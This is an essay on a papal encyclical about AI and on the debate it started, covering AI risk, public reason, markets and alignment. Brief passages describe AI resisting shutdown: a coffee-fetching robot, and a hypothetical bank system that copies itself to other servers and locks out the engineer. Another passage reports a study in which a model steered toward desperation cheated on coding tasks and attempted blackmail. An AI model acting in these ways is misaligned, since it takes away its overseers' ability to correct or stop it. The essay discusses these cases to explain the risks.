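The argument begins with how AI systems are trained. Training may give a system goals, but developers do not write those goals and cannot simply look them up. A system that has learned to please its testers may behave just like one that shares their aims until it has a chance to act differently.

The next step in the argument is that almost any goal would give a capable system a reason to avoid being switched off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, imagines a robot whose owner sends it for coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, although nobody gave it a fear of death. Money, computing power and extra copies of itself would also help a system with most tasks. Engineers can restart a weak system that behaves like this, but they might fail to stop one that plans, persuades and hacks better than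 they do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about this danger for more than twenty years, gives a deliberately modest example in which engineers ask an extremely powerful system to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and then do nothing more. He thinks nobody knows how to build a system that would do this without causing a catastrophe in the process. If he is right, it hardly matters whether a pope, a parliament or a company chooses the task.

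The same argument applies to the asylum case. The woman whose claim the ministry refuses may persuade a court that a human being must hear her, but the ruling helps her only if the ministry can control its software well enough to carry it out.

People can also correct most injustices later, at least in part. A government that lets companies automate too many jobs can change its policy ten years later. Nobody can correct extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. So even someone who cares more about justice than about survival has a reason to protect human control, because without it people could no longer correct injustices.

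The risk doesn't have to be high for this to matter. According to The Catholic Herald's *Cardinal Parolin on AI*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent, and that his company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Suppose the true figure is only 2 percent, and better safety work would halve it. With about 8 billion people alive, that work would save 80 million lives in expectation. All such figures are guesses, since there are no past cases of superintelligence to base them on. But to justify ignoring the danger, a person needs to be confident that it is tiny, not just unsure whether it is large.

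How much the argument proves depends on what "first" means. A hospital needs electricity before it can do anything else, but it should still hire doctors before the supply is perfect. Most people who argue about asylum law could not do alignment research anyway, so their arguments take little effort away from it. The claim of priority matters more when preventing loss of control conflicts with another aim, as when a government must choose between spreading the strongest models widely for fairness and keeping them where somebody can monitor them.

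### Extinction and superintelligence in *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo warns in the encyclical about weapons, unemployment and private power, but he does not discuss the possibility of a misaligned superintelligence wiping people out. In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, calls this omission "bizarre" in such a wide-ranging document. He worries that readers will conclude that the danger is too remote to take seriously. He also thinks Leo's treatment of work is superficial, but he would readily forgive that for the sake of an alliance against reckless AI companies.

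Häggström welcomes Leo's choice of AI as a subject, and he especially likes paragraph 107, in which Leo asks for public debate about the morality built into AI systems and for politics that can slow things down. He also says that an AI model very likely wrote part of the encyclical, citing analyses by Daniel Filan and a writer called Linch, and he finds it "icky" that AI might influence how people prepare for AI. Even if he is right, the drafters may have decided every point themselves and used the software to polish the prose, a use he does not object to.

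Mowshowitz welcomes the pope's moral clarity but thinks Leo deals only with "relatively mundane AI dangers" because he does not see what AI could become. For instance, Leo wants an international agreement to curb the arms race in weapons technology, but Mowshowitz thinks the agreement should cover the most advanced AI instead.

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan in 2025, has a different complaint. In posts that Mowshowitz quotes, he asks the Church to consider what people should do "as we are eclipsed as the smartest entities on the planet". This could happen without any disaster. If a perfectly obedient system diagnosed illness and wrote sermons better than anybody alive, doctors and priests would still have to work out what their purpose was. The Vatican's view that a person's worth does not depend on skill is only the beginning of an answer. Ball, too, loved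 Leo's use of Nehemiah and his phrase "construction sites of history".

Carlo Martinucci, a Catholic who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent, replied that these critics had expected the wrong thing. He reads the encyclical as a letter about Catholic social teaching in a time that AI is shaping, rather than a letter about AI. This explains why Leo spends two chapters on doctrine, but not the omission, because Catholic social teaching can address threats that could end the world. John XXIII wrote his 1963 encyclical on peace with nuclear war in mind, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis.

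The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, published sixteen months earlier, had also noted that some researchers see an "existential risk" in AI that could threaten humanity's survival, and it had asked people to take the danger seriously. That passage concerns autonomous weapons, but it is strong evidence that people in the Vatican already knew of the problem.

### What Leo and his cardinals have said since

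At the launch in May, Leo came close to the subject of loss of control, though he was talking about weapons rather than AI in general. According to The Catholic Weekly's *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* (2026), he said he had listened to "very troubling voices" in the industry, who warned him of autonomous weapons beyond effective human governance.

This changed in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in posts that drew 172 million views. On 16 September Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's Secretary of State, told a conference at the Italian parliament that "the future of humanity is really at stake here". He asked for common rules and worried that some countries "want to go it alone", The Catholic Herald reported.

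Twelve days later, on the flight home from France, a journalist asked Leo whether AI might wipe out humanity. He said he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night, but that people should take the experts' concerns seriously (Mares, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV says he's not losing sleep over AI apocalypse fears*). He also denied that the concerns were "fake news". President Trump had called them a "hoax" at the United Nations the week before (The Straits Times, 2026, *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'*). Leo said the Vatican was trying, through dialogue and study, to keep AI from ever reaching "a point where it could destroy humanity".

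In his speech of 30 October, Leo said that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, reprints the passage in *Report from the Vatican* (2026) and describes a small private meeting earlier that day where Russell and Max Tegmark spoke. Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, has praised the Vatican's "strong moral leadership", according to Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI*.

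Leo has now addressed the danger that his critics accused him of ignoring, but he did so in an answer to a journalist and a short speech, which have much less authority than an encyclical. The Vatican may also have other priorities. Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads its AI commission, has recently stressed new forms of slavery and young people's need for intellectual humility and a love of truth (Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Czerny warns of ‘new forms of slavery’ in AI age*).

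### Paragraphs 98 and 99

Häggström and Mowshowitz both trace the omission to Leo's view of what AI is, which he sets out in two neighbouring paragraphs. In paragraph 98 he warns that any statement about AI may soon be out of date, and that everyone, including the designers, has only a limited understanding of how these systems work. He says developers have "cultivated" them more than "built" them, by creating a framework in which the intelligence grows. Scientists do not yet know how the systems represent things internally or what computations they perform.

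Both critics admire this paragraph. An alignment researcher could use it as the first premise of the case for control, because no one can vouch for the aims of a system that wasn't designed in detail.

In paragraph 99 Leo is much more confident. He says that AI systems "merely imitate certain functions of human intelligence", though they often surpass people in speed and computing capacity. In his view, they have no body, feel no joy or pain, and do not know love, work or friendship from within. They have no moral conscience and do not understand what they produce. When they "learn", they adapt statistically to data and feedback, whereas a person grows through choices, mistakes and forgiveness.

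Häggström sees some tension between the two paragraphs, though perhaps not a full contradiction. If nobody knows what goes on inside these systems, how does Leo know that they don't understand anything? He can know it only if his reasons don't depend on the details, just as we can know that a picture of a fire gives no heat without examining every pixel.

Mowshowitz complains that Leo mostly asserts these things without arguing for them. Catholic philosophy does have arguments for them, one of which goes back to Aristotle's distinction between living things and artefacts. Aristotle observed that if you plant a wooden bed and it sprouts, it grows into a tree and not another bed. The wood has its own way of growing, while the bed has only the purpose a carpenter gave it. A Catholic in this tradition will say that a computer is like the bed, and that things can go well or badly for its owner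 but never for the computer itself.

Another argument, about thought, goes back to Aquinas, who held that the intellect can grasp what a triangle is in general, while any material triangle is only a particular one. The American philosopher James Ross gave a modern version in 1992. A pocket calculator that has never handled a number above a trillion may be adding, or it may be following a rule that agrees with addition up to a trillion and then departs from it. Ross thought that no physical fact about the calculator determines which, but that a person who adds really does mean addition. He concluded that human thought can't be wholly physical and that machines do not think.

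A critic will say that a brain has also handled only finitely many sums, so if the doubt is sound, it applies to people too. Ross accepted that it applies to brains, but he thought we could be sure that we add, so there must be more to us than a brain. Someone less sure of this will conclude that meaning addition is a matter of degree, and that machines may do it too.

Häggström objects more directly to Leo's remark about statistical adaptation. He thinks it hints at a bad inference, from the simplicity of a system's parts to the absence of intelligence in the whole. Human brains consist of atoms "mindlessly bumping into each other", yet intelligence emerges from them. He allows that Leo has an answer, because Leo believes people also have immortal souls from God. Häggström thinks this position is mistaken but coherent, and he respects it more than that of secular critics who also deny that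 AI systems are intelligent but can't appeal to a soul.

If the soul makes the difference, it no longer matters that chatbots work by statistics, and people who do not believe in souls have little reason to accept paragraph 99. This answer also invites a question that the British mathematician Alan Turing raised in 1950. If God can give a soul to anything he likes, why not to a machine? Turing suggested that engineers would then be like parents, who provide a home for souls that God creates. The Vatican has a reply in *Antiqua et Nova*, which describes the soul as what makes a living human body alive and human, rather than as something separate housed inside it. On this view, a computer is the wrong sort of thing to have a soul.

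Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "understand". A chatbot that finds the mistake in a student's proof understands the proof in the sense a teacher would use when marking an exam. Leo means a richer kind of understanding that requires affection, relationships and a spiritual life, and he may well be right that chatbots lack it. But only the teacher's sense matters for what a system can do.

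### Internal states that mirror emotions

Anthropic's Chris Olah leads a team that studies what happens inside AI models. At the launch, he said that his team keeps finding "internal states that functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", along with evidence of introspection, and added, "I don't know what that means" (*Address by Christopher Olah*, 2026). Ball thought this flatly contradicted Leo's paragraph 99. Mowshowitz saw no necessary contradiction, because a state can function as fear does in a person without anyone feeling afraid.

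Olah did not name the research, but he probably had two Anthropic studies in mind. In 2025 Jack Lindsey tested whether a model can notice changes in its own processing. He identified the pattern of internal activity that goes with an idea, inserted it while the model was working on something else, and asked whether the model noticed an unusual thought. The best model he tested, Claude Opus 4.1, noticed and named the idea about 20 percent of the time. It almost never reported an inserted thought when there was none.

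In the other study, from 2026, researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who feel each of 171 emotions, and they recorded the pattern of activity in the model that went with each emotion. They then looked for these patterns elsewhere and found that when a user described taking larger and larger doses of a painkiller, the fear pattern grew stronger and the calm pattern weaker. The researchers also strengthened some patterns artificially. Strengthening the one for desperation made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly, and to blackmail someone in a staged scenario.

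Neither study measured whether the model feels anything. A model that learns from human writing has to keep track of fear to predict what frightened people will write, and Olah compares training a model to bringing a fictional character to life. A follower of Aquinas could accept every result and still agree with Leo, while a philosopher who thinks that anything that functions as a mind is a mind would count the results as some evidence of feeling. Whichever of them is right, engineers need to know about the desperation pattern because it affects whether the model cheats.

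### Experience, responsibility and danger

People on both sides often conflate three claims about AI: that it has no experience, that it cannot be morally responsible, and that it cannot become dangerously capable. The third does not follow from the first two. Leo makes the first two claims in paragraph 99. Häggström suspects that they led Leo to assume the third, and Mowshowitz thinks Leo implies it when he treats AI as a mere tool.

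A being can have experiences without being morally responsible for its actions. A dog feels pain, but we do not hold it morally responsible when it bites. Something can also be dangerous without having either experience or responsibility. The smallpox virus killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century without feeling or intending anything. A virus does not plan, as a system would have to do to escape human control, but chess programs do plan in the relevant sense. They give up a queen to win the game several moves later, and they have been beating world champions since the 1990s, whether or not they want to win.

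Suppose a bank has an AI system keep its payments running and lets the system change its own software. In training, the system earned less reward whenever the payments stopped. When an engineer tries to shut it down for repairs, it copies itself to another company's servers and locks her out. To prevent this, the bank needs to know what the system will do when she tries to shut it down, which is a separate question from whether it dreads being off.

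If Leo is right that AI has no conscience, the bank has more reason to worry. An employee ordered to keep the payments running no matter what would refuse at some point, out of pity, shame or fear of prison. The software has no such restraint unless engineers manage to build in a substitute, which is a large part of what alignment researchers are trying to do.

The best argument from paragraph 99 to the conclusion that AI is safe goes as follows. A system that does not understand what it is doing will fail when it meets something unlike its training, so people will always be able to outwit it. This is a prediction about performance, so we have to test it. If a system copes well with new problems, either it understands in the sense the prediction requires or it can manage without understanding. AI systems already write working software on request, which many people would once have said requires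 understanding.

Leo does not seem to think that the claim about danger follows. In October he repeated the central lines of paragraph 99 and, in the same speech, warned against powerful systems that nobody can control. This counts against the theory that his view of AI minds explains his silence in May, though he may have changed his mind about the danger over the summer.

Whether AI has experience still matters for what we might owe it. In October Leo also opposed legal personhood for AI, because it would obscure human responsibility and leave victims to confront "a faceless entity". That argument would hold even if AI systems could suffer, since a company could still use one to avoid responsibility. But we would then have duties to the systems too, as Rabbi Navon argues about conscious robots. Mowshowitz complains that Leo cannot discuss such duties because he has ruled out the possibility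 that AI could suffer.

### The race as a question of ends and authority

A religious critic can accept the whole case for control and still deny that control comes before the questions of what AI is for and who has the authority to build it. The technical problem becomes urgent only if somebody decides to build a superintelligence without knowing how to control it. That decision needs a purpose good enough to justify the danger, and whoever makes it needs the right to expose everybody else to that danger.

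Coxon made much the same point from inside the industry when he called the race a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". Similarly, if a drug company's own head of safety thought its next trial had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone on earth, he would not persuade the ethics board to approve it by saying that his team was working hard on the problem. Some people might accept the risk because the drug might cure cancer, but they could not accept it on behalf of their neighbours.

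Unlike the drug company, AI companies can answer that their rivals will build the system anyway. Anthropic has defended its existence this way since 2023, arguing that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. Safety work can then become a justification for the race. Suppose each of two companies puts the chance of disaster at 4 percent if it finishes first and 8 percent if its rival does. They can't both be right, but each has a reason to hurry. If both figures would fall to 2 percent without the hurry, each company would, by its own estimates, be safer under an agreement to slow down.

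Safety research can speed up the race more directly. In 2017, researchers worried about AI risk helped develop the method of training models on people's preferences. It made models easier to steer, and it also helped turn them into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use. Those products brought in the money for larger models.

Leo raised a related suspicion on the flight from France. He had read that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, claimed to have found a way to insert guardrails into AI. "He's the same one, however, that says there should be no limits placed", Leo said. Huang could reply that good guardrails make regulation unnecessary, but somebody outside the company would have to check that they work, and somebody would have to make companies use them.

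None of this shows that safety researchers are insincere or should stop. If one careful company withdrew while the others carried on, the result might be worse, and some of the research needs access to the strongest models. The technical problem would also remain after any pause. The religious reply gives strong reason not to postpone the decision about whether to race until the technical work is done, but little reason to doubt that the work is necessary. Many alignment researchers already accept this. Marcus says that at the October meeting in Rome he agreed with Russell that the industry's current path is untenable, and with another speaker, Valérie Pisano, that people mistakenly see it as inevitable.

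The argument from irreversibility also applies to AI that stays under human control. If an immensely capable system did exactly what its owner told it, a dictator who owned it might never lose power, and his subjects could no more correct that than they could correct a takeover by the machine. Anyone who puts control first because some mistakes are permanent should therefore want to settle who will control the system before anyone builds it.

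An agreement to slow down would create a new authority. Leo wants international institutions, and in October he called them perhaps the "most urgent" need, according to Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026). To enforce a limit on training, such a body might have to inspect every large data centre in the world and shut some of them down. Subsidiarity allows this where smaller bodies cannot manage alone, and a race between countries is one of the clearest cases. Still, the inspectors would have great power over a technology that everyone wants, and the villages and schools whose choices Leo hopes to protect would have very little say in how the inspectors used that power.

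## The reply that no religion should set the goals of AI

A person can agree with Leo that AI companies have no mandate to choose everyone's goals and still think a church has no better claim. Liberal philosophers object that a law binds believers and unbelievers alike, so it needs reasons that both could accept. Defenders of markets want fewer such laws and would let people pursue their own goals by choosing which products to use. Many people also doubt that the Catholic Church, given its history, should lecture others about power.

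### Public reason

In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1997) starts from the fact that people in free countries disagree about religion and the good life. He expects this to continue because free institutions normally produce such disagreement. A majority that uses the state's power over everyone therefore needs to justify this with more than its own creed.

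His test is reciprocity. People who propose a basic rule must think it at least reasonable for others to accept it as free and equal citizens, not because they are manipulated or under someone's power. The others must be able to accept the reason for the rule, not just understand it. Michael Servetus, whom Geneva burned for heresy in 1553, could understand why John Calvin wanted him burned, but nobody could expect him to accept the reason.

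Public reason is the liberal idea that laws binding everyone should rest on reasons that citizens of different faiths and none can accept, such as equal rights or fair opportunity. Rawls treats this as a moral duty, not a legal one, and applies it only to constitutional questions and basic justice. It falls mainly on judges, officials and candidates, though he also asks voters to think as if they were legislators. Churches, universities and newspapers may argue however they like, so Leo's encyclical did not breach Rawls's standard. A Catholic member of parliament who turns one of Leo's proposals into law on a matter of basic justice would also have to offer reasons that citizens of other faiths and none can accept.

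Under what Rawls calls the proviso, anyone, including a legislator, may bring religious arguments into politics at any time, provided that sufficient political reasons for the same conclusion are given in due course. He leaves open how soon "in due course" is and who has to give the reasons. He thinks the American abolitionists and the civil rights movement met the proviso, however religious their speeches were, because their demands supported basic constitutional values. He also accepts Catholic ideas of the common good and solidarity when they are expressed in political terms.

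Much of Leo's case about authority passes easily. Nobody has to believe in God to think that the woman whose asylum claim the ministry refuses should get reasons and a hearing. Leo's view of work seems less promising, because it rests on a belief about what makes a human life go well. But Rawls reached a similar policy by another route. In his 1996 introduction to *Political Liberalism*, he wanted government to act as employer of last resort, since people with no chance of meaningful work lose their self-respect and their sense of belonging to society. Leo's praise of human limits would do worst. If a government banned a drug that slowed ageing because finitude is good for us, it could not expect people who think that death is the end to accept its reason. (Leo proposes no such ban.)

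Secular doctrines face the same test. Rawls distinguishes public reason from secular reason, and he thinks a philosophy covering the whole of life is no better a basis for law just because it is secular. A government minister who defended a superintelligence project because it would maximise happiness across the galaxy would be in the same position as a bishop quoting Genesis. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *The Pope vs. Silicon Valley*, complains that AI executives now act as priests and prophets. He would leave religion to the pope and have the executives build "things people actually want".

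### What public reason asks of believers

Suppose a parliament is considering a bill to stop hospitals from using AI to rank intensive-care patients partly by their future earnings. One member supports it because she believes that God made every patient in his own image. The Protestant philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff argued in 1997 that many believers think they must base their decisions about justice on their faith. If we tell this member to decide on other grounds, we restrict her religion, and we ask nothing comparable of a colleague whose convictions are secular.

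Rawls can reply that he asks her to add a reason, not to give up the one she has. This is a good reply if she can find a second reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religion and Political Theory* describes the view of critics such as Christopher Eberle, who think she should search hard for reasons her opponents can share, listen to their criticism and be ready to change her mind, but may still vote as her conscience tells her if the search fails. A duty to look for shared reasons does not settle what she should do if she finds none. These critics also want the duty to apply to secular members, who would look for religious reasons that might persuade her.

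The encyclopedia also describes a difficulty in the phrase "reasons everyone can accept". Some thoughtful people reject even religious freedom, so liberals usually take the phrase to mean reasons that people would accept if they were reasonable and well informed, not reasons that everyone accepts now. Its example is Sayyid Qutb, an Egyptian Islamist who argued from prison, in a learned commentary on the Qur'an, that the state should enforce Islamic law. Qutb would have said that well-informed people know the Qur'an comes from God. To answer him, the liberal must either take a side about religion or, as Rawls does, count as reasonable only those who already see their fellow citizens as free and equal. Rawls's choice is consistent, but it makes public reason a morality for people who share that view rather than a neutral standard for judging every morality. This matters little in the argument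 about AI, because Leo and most of his critics do see their fellow citizens as free and equal.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who was not religious, accepted part of Wolterstorff's complaint. In a 2005 lecture he said that a liberal state must not place "an undue mental and psychological burden" on believers by making them split themselves into a public and a private half. He would therefore let citizens use wholly religious language in public debate, even if they cannot find a secular equivalent. Only "parliaments, courts, ministries and administrations" must use terms that everyone can follow, a rule he called the institutional proviso, according to *From Jürgen Habermas to George Lindbeck*.

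The member could therefore tell a rally that God made every patient without adding a secular reason. Inside parliament, though, Habermas is stricter than Rawls, because he requires religious reasons to be translated before they are brought there. He wanted secular citizens to help with the translation because he thought they had something to learn from it. Giorgi Areshidze, in *Taking Religion Seriously?*, points out that Habermas goes further than Rawls by holding that religions express truths on which the moral health of democracies still depends. The Immanent Frame's *Translation and transformation* (2008) adds that such exchanges involve more than translation, because the participants may change until they can understand each other.

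### One Vatican sentence in secular terms

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* has a sentence that would suit the hospital debate well. It holds that a person's worth depends on the inherent dignity of being created in God's image, not on skills, achievements or success.

Almost all of the part about skills can be translated into secular terms. The member can tell parliament that a public hospital serves equal citizens, and that a cleaner could not reasonably accept a rule that gives her bed to a banker because he earns more. Atheists can accept this reason and write it into law.

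Translating a religious belief into secular terms removes the part about God, though something can replace it. In a 2004 discussion with Joseph Ratzinger, the future Pope Benedict XVI, Habermas gave the example of the belief that people are made in God's image, which he said had been successfully translated into the idea of an equal dignity that everyone must respect. But in a 2001 speech he said that something was lost when sin became mere guilt.

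Wolterstorff thinks the foundation gets lost here. According to him, secular philosophers base human worth on some capacity, usually reason, which people have to different degrees and which a newborn or a man with advanced dementia may lack. He holds that only God's love can make people's worth equal, because God loves them all equally. Rawls had an answer to the objection about degrees, which was that everybody above some minimum of moral capacity can have the same status, just as all points inside a circle are equally inside it, whatever their distance from the centre.

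But this does not help people below the minimum. Rawls bases equal citizenship on a capacity for justice and a capacity to form and revise a plan of life, and a permanently unconscious patient has neither. A liberal can find other reasons to protect her, such as the wishes she once expressed, but the Vatican's sentence covers her without further argument. And if an AI system ever had both capacities, only the secular version would give us some reason to treat it as an equal. So the members could all vote for the hospital bill and then disagree about how to treat the unconscious patient or the machine.

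In *Religious Reasons in the Public Sphere*, Duclos doubts that translation is the right remedy. He argues that religious reasons may already be accessible to everyone, and so need no translation, or may be impossible to translate. The first possibility fits the Vatican's sentence rather well. An atheist in parliament understands the claim that God made people in his image but thinks it is false. Rewording it will not change his mind, though the hospital bill can pass without that claim.

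### The case for choice and competition

Defenders of markets would instead deal with disagreement about the good life by letting buyers choose. If parliament decides what a tutoring program is for, everyone has to accept the majority's choice. If schools buy their own programs, a Catholic school can choose one that teaches the catechism and the school next door can choose one that leaves it out, without either having to persuade the other. They also argue that a company will lose users to a rival if it preaches at them, while a ministry would keep its budget if it did the same.

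The best-known reply of this kind to the encyclical came from David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House AI "czar" who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council. He agreed that AI must serve human dignity. But if we give governments sweeping power over AI in the name of safety, he asked on X, how do we stop them from using it to "censor, surveil, and control citizens", as George Orwell foretold? He called this "the real alignment problem", according to MRC Free Speech America, a conservative group that supports him. His objection is much better than that of the investor Peter Thiel, who said that the pope was acting as a "Chinese communist agent", according to the National Catholic Reporter.

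Rude Vulture's *Venture Capitalists Are Unhappy With The Pope's Anti AI Crusade* quotes more of Sacks's reasoning from the All-In podcast. Like Leo, he fears concentrated power, which he considers the biggest risk of AI. To prevent it, he would rely on "five frontier labs competing very aggressively". He expects that bodies set up to oversee AI would become censors, as he thinks the "trust and safety" teams of social media companies did. That precedent fits his argument poorly, because those teams worked for private companies that were competing with one another. He could reply that officials pressured them, but officials can do that without an AI regulator, so keeping regulation away would not remove the danger of censorship.

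Bill Gurley, another investor who spoke on the podcast, argued more broadly for letting industry proceed without interference. He said Leo XIII "got the whole thing precisely wrong" in his 1891 warning about industry. By Gurley's figures, real wages have since risen eight- to tenfold, life expectancy has gone up 60 percent, workplace deaths have fallen by a factor of 40, and child labour in the United States has dropped from 18 percent to zero.

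These are enormous gains, and anyone who wants to slow AI down should have to explain why AI would not bring more of them. But Leo XIII asked for a living wage, shorter hours, limits on child labour and the right to form workers' associations. He did not predict that industry would make people poorer. Governments and unions achieved much of what he asked for over the following decades, so some of the gains Gurley cites may have come from these reforms, though it is hard to say how many. Child labour in America had already fallen to about 5 percent by 1930, eight years before the federal law that banned most of it, partly because states had passed their own laws and partly because better-paid parents no longer needed their children's wages. Gurley's history shows how much growth can do, but it does not show that growth would have produced the same gains without reform.

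The harm caused by delay is the most urgent part of the case. *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*, a Fox News opinion piece, cites a Harvard model that found nearly 8,000 approved drugs that might also treat other diseases. If one of them would save 1,000 people a year, 2,000 people would die because of a two-year delay, and nobody would ever know who they were. However, most such candidates fail when doctors test them, and the testing is itself a public control on a competitive market. People accept it because patients can't judge for themselves whether a drug is safe. A defender of markets therefore needs to say which AI products are like drugs and which are like novels, for which choice and competition work very well.

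### Whether private control is also rule

Leo's answer to Sacks is that private control of AI is already a form of rule. In paragraph 107 he warns that those who control AI will otherwise impose their own moral vision, which will become "the invisible infrastructure of these systems". Pirate Wires (2026), a publication that usually sides with the technology industry, called his case "not stupid", because a tiny number of people now influence billions of others, as well as the American military and the financial system. Marcus asked Sacks directly whether we are not already leaving unelected companies the power to censor and surveil that Sacks fears in governments.

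If they are right, Rawls's test applies to the companies too. He wrote it for laws and officials, and he left private associations free to follow any doctrine because he assumed people could leave them. A tenant whose city uses a company's software to rank her has not joined an association and cannot leave. She can fairly ask for reasons she could accept, whether the software's values come from religious doctrine or from a product team.

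This shows that Sacks has overlooked a danger, but he may still be right about the one he describes. A company can hide a woman's posts, but a government can also imprison her. Marcus's question supports Sacks here, because Marcus went on to complain that the authorities were punishing companies for refusing to let their systems be used for government surveillance. Where that happens, a company's independence protects citizens, and a law that weakened the company would leave them more exposed. The worst case is a government and its AI suppliers working together, and neither competition among five laboratories nor a powerful regulator would reliably prevent that.

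Sacks's objection also applies much more to some kinds of public control than to others. Suppose one bill lets a minister block any AI model that he considers harmful to social cohesion, and another lets anyone whom an automated system turns down demand reasons in court. The minister could use the first bill against his critics, but the second gives him no power over what anyone says, and citizens could use it against him. Much of what Leo wants is like the second bill, such as open discussion of the moral frameworks in AI and a chance for communities to take part.

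The difficult cases are in between. Leo also wants politics capable of "slowing things down", which means someone must have the power to do so. An official with the power to hold back a model until its makers show that it will not help build a weapon could also use that power against a company that has annoyed the president. Published criteria, short deadlines and appeals to a court would reduce this danger but not remove it. Sacks objected even to a milder arrangement. According to Politico's account in DHInsights, he told President Trump in May 2026 that federal review of models before release would slow innovation, and said the industry feared that a voluntary scheme might later become compulsory.

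Sacks said he would rely on competition as a safeguard "as long as the market is competitive". If five laboratories became two, his argument would seem to imply that they should be broken up or restrained, which only a government could do. So Sacks and Leo agree more than their language suggests. Both fear that a few people will use AI to control the rest, but they disagree about who is more likely to do it.

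### The Church's own standing

Leo says that the Church proposes its teaching and does not impose it. That is true of the encyclical, which no government has to follow, but his proposals include treaties and laws, which governments would impose. His assurance therefore answers the fear of the Church's power but not the liberal's objection, which concerns the reasons for a law, whoever suggested it.

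The assurance would also have been false for much of the Church's history. Ireland's constitution forbade divorce to Catholics and non-Catholics alike from 1937 to 1995. The Church fully endorsed liberal democracy only in the mid-twentieth century, as Contending Modernities' *A Tale of Two Cities* recounts. Leo now praises democracy for keeping power away from "small elite groups". Critics will notice that 133 cardinals, all men appointed by popes, elected Leo himself, and will ask why a billion Catholics have no say in choosing their leader if participation is so important.

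A Catholic can answer that Christ entrusted the Church with a teaching that no majority may change, while people invent the rules for AI and can change them. An unbeliever will not accept the claim about Christ. But the inconsistency, if it is one, does not weaken Leo's argument about companies. If a doctor who smokes presents data on lung cancer, others can check the data regardless of his habit.

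Leo's habit would matter if he asked readers to take his word for it, and so would the Church's record on slavery. In 1452 Pope Nicholas V authorised the king of Portugal to enslave non-Christians. Nicholas believed that God had made them in his own image, as did generations of Christian slave owners, and abolitionists later used the same belief against slavery. Because sincere people can hold this doctrine and reach either conclusion, it is not a safe guide without argument and outside criticism, and "the Church teaches it" can't be a sufficient reason for a law about AI. Leo does not hide this history. *I'm an AI founder*, published in City AM, credits him with not speaking from "institutional innocence" and reads the apology for slavery as a warning not to repeat the mistake.

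The Church's concealment of sexual abuse is evidence about institutions more than about doctrine. Bishops who believed they were protecting something holy moved offenders to new parishes, and it took courts, journalists and victims to stop them. This history is a reason to distrust the Church's good intentions, but also to accept Leo's demand for outside checks, since AI companies too tend to believe they are protecting something important.

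The Church also has some power over people who never joined it. More than one in seven hospital patients in the United States is in a Catholic hospital, where the bishops' directives forbid sterilisation and some other treatments whatever the patient believes. Some towns have no other hospital nearby. If a Catholic hospital used AI to advise patients, somebody would have to decide whether the advice covers treatments the hospital does not provide. By Leo's standard, the patients should have a part in that decision.

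## Whether alignment can settle whose values AI follows

In paragraph 107 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, the only one about alignment, Leo argues that "a more moral AI is not enough" if only a small group decides what counts as moral. He says we cannot be satisfied with "the moralization of machines", by which he means the "so-called 'alignment' of AI with human values", unless we also have the courage to insist that people be able to discuss the ethical frameworks openly and judge them by "shared standards of social justice". Otherwise, he fears, whoever runs the systems will build a private morality into them, where users cannot see it.

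The philosopher Steven Umbrello has turned this paragraph into an explicit argument. In *Industry Self-Flagging and the Insufficiency Critique of Alignment* (2026), he calls it the insufficiency critique and gives it three premises:

1. AI systems necessarily encode some moral vision in what they refuse, recommend, classify and optimise.
2. Whoever controls training and alignment determines that vision.
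3. Without public, political deliberation about it, a small group's moral vision becomes the default ethical infrastructure of public life.

He concludes that alignment is necessary but insufficient. What is missing is public deliberation, and better alignment techniques cannot supply it.

### Testing the premises

Chatbots fit the first premise well. Suppose a fifteen-year-old asks one whether to tell her parents that she has stopped believing in God. It can encourage her, discourage her, set out the considerations or refuse to discuss it, but each response gives more weight to some things, such as honesty, privacy or her parents' authority, than to others. "Necessarily" is too strong for software in general, since a program that sharpens photographs takes no significant moral position. "Moral vision" suggests something more coherent than the mix of tendencies a model may pick up in training.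 But the argument needs only the weaker claim that systems which advise or judge people favour some values over others.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives a less obvious reason to accept this. Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, doubts that engineers can solve the technical problem first and add whatever values they like afterwards. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a reward, which resembles utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Training a system this way to respect rights that no amount of benefit can override is harder. If he is right, a Catholic who thinks that some acts are always wrong may find the method biased against her view before anyone has chosen which values to add. The bias is probably weaker now than when he wrote, because developers can train models on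 principles written in ordinary language.

On the second premise, OpenAI describes its own role much as Umbrello does. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company says it writes the Model Spec, its public account of how its models should behave, and trains the models to respect the boundaries it sets. Developers and users direct the models within those boundaries. But OpenAI's control is incomplete. It admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). Training on the writing of millions of people also gives a model some preferences that nobody chose.

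A company can reliably impose a moral vision through its model only if it can control the model, and perfect alignment would give it that control. So the second premise becomes truer as alignment improves, and Leo's question about who chooses the values becomes more pressing.

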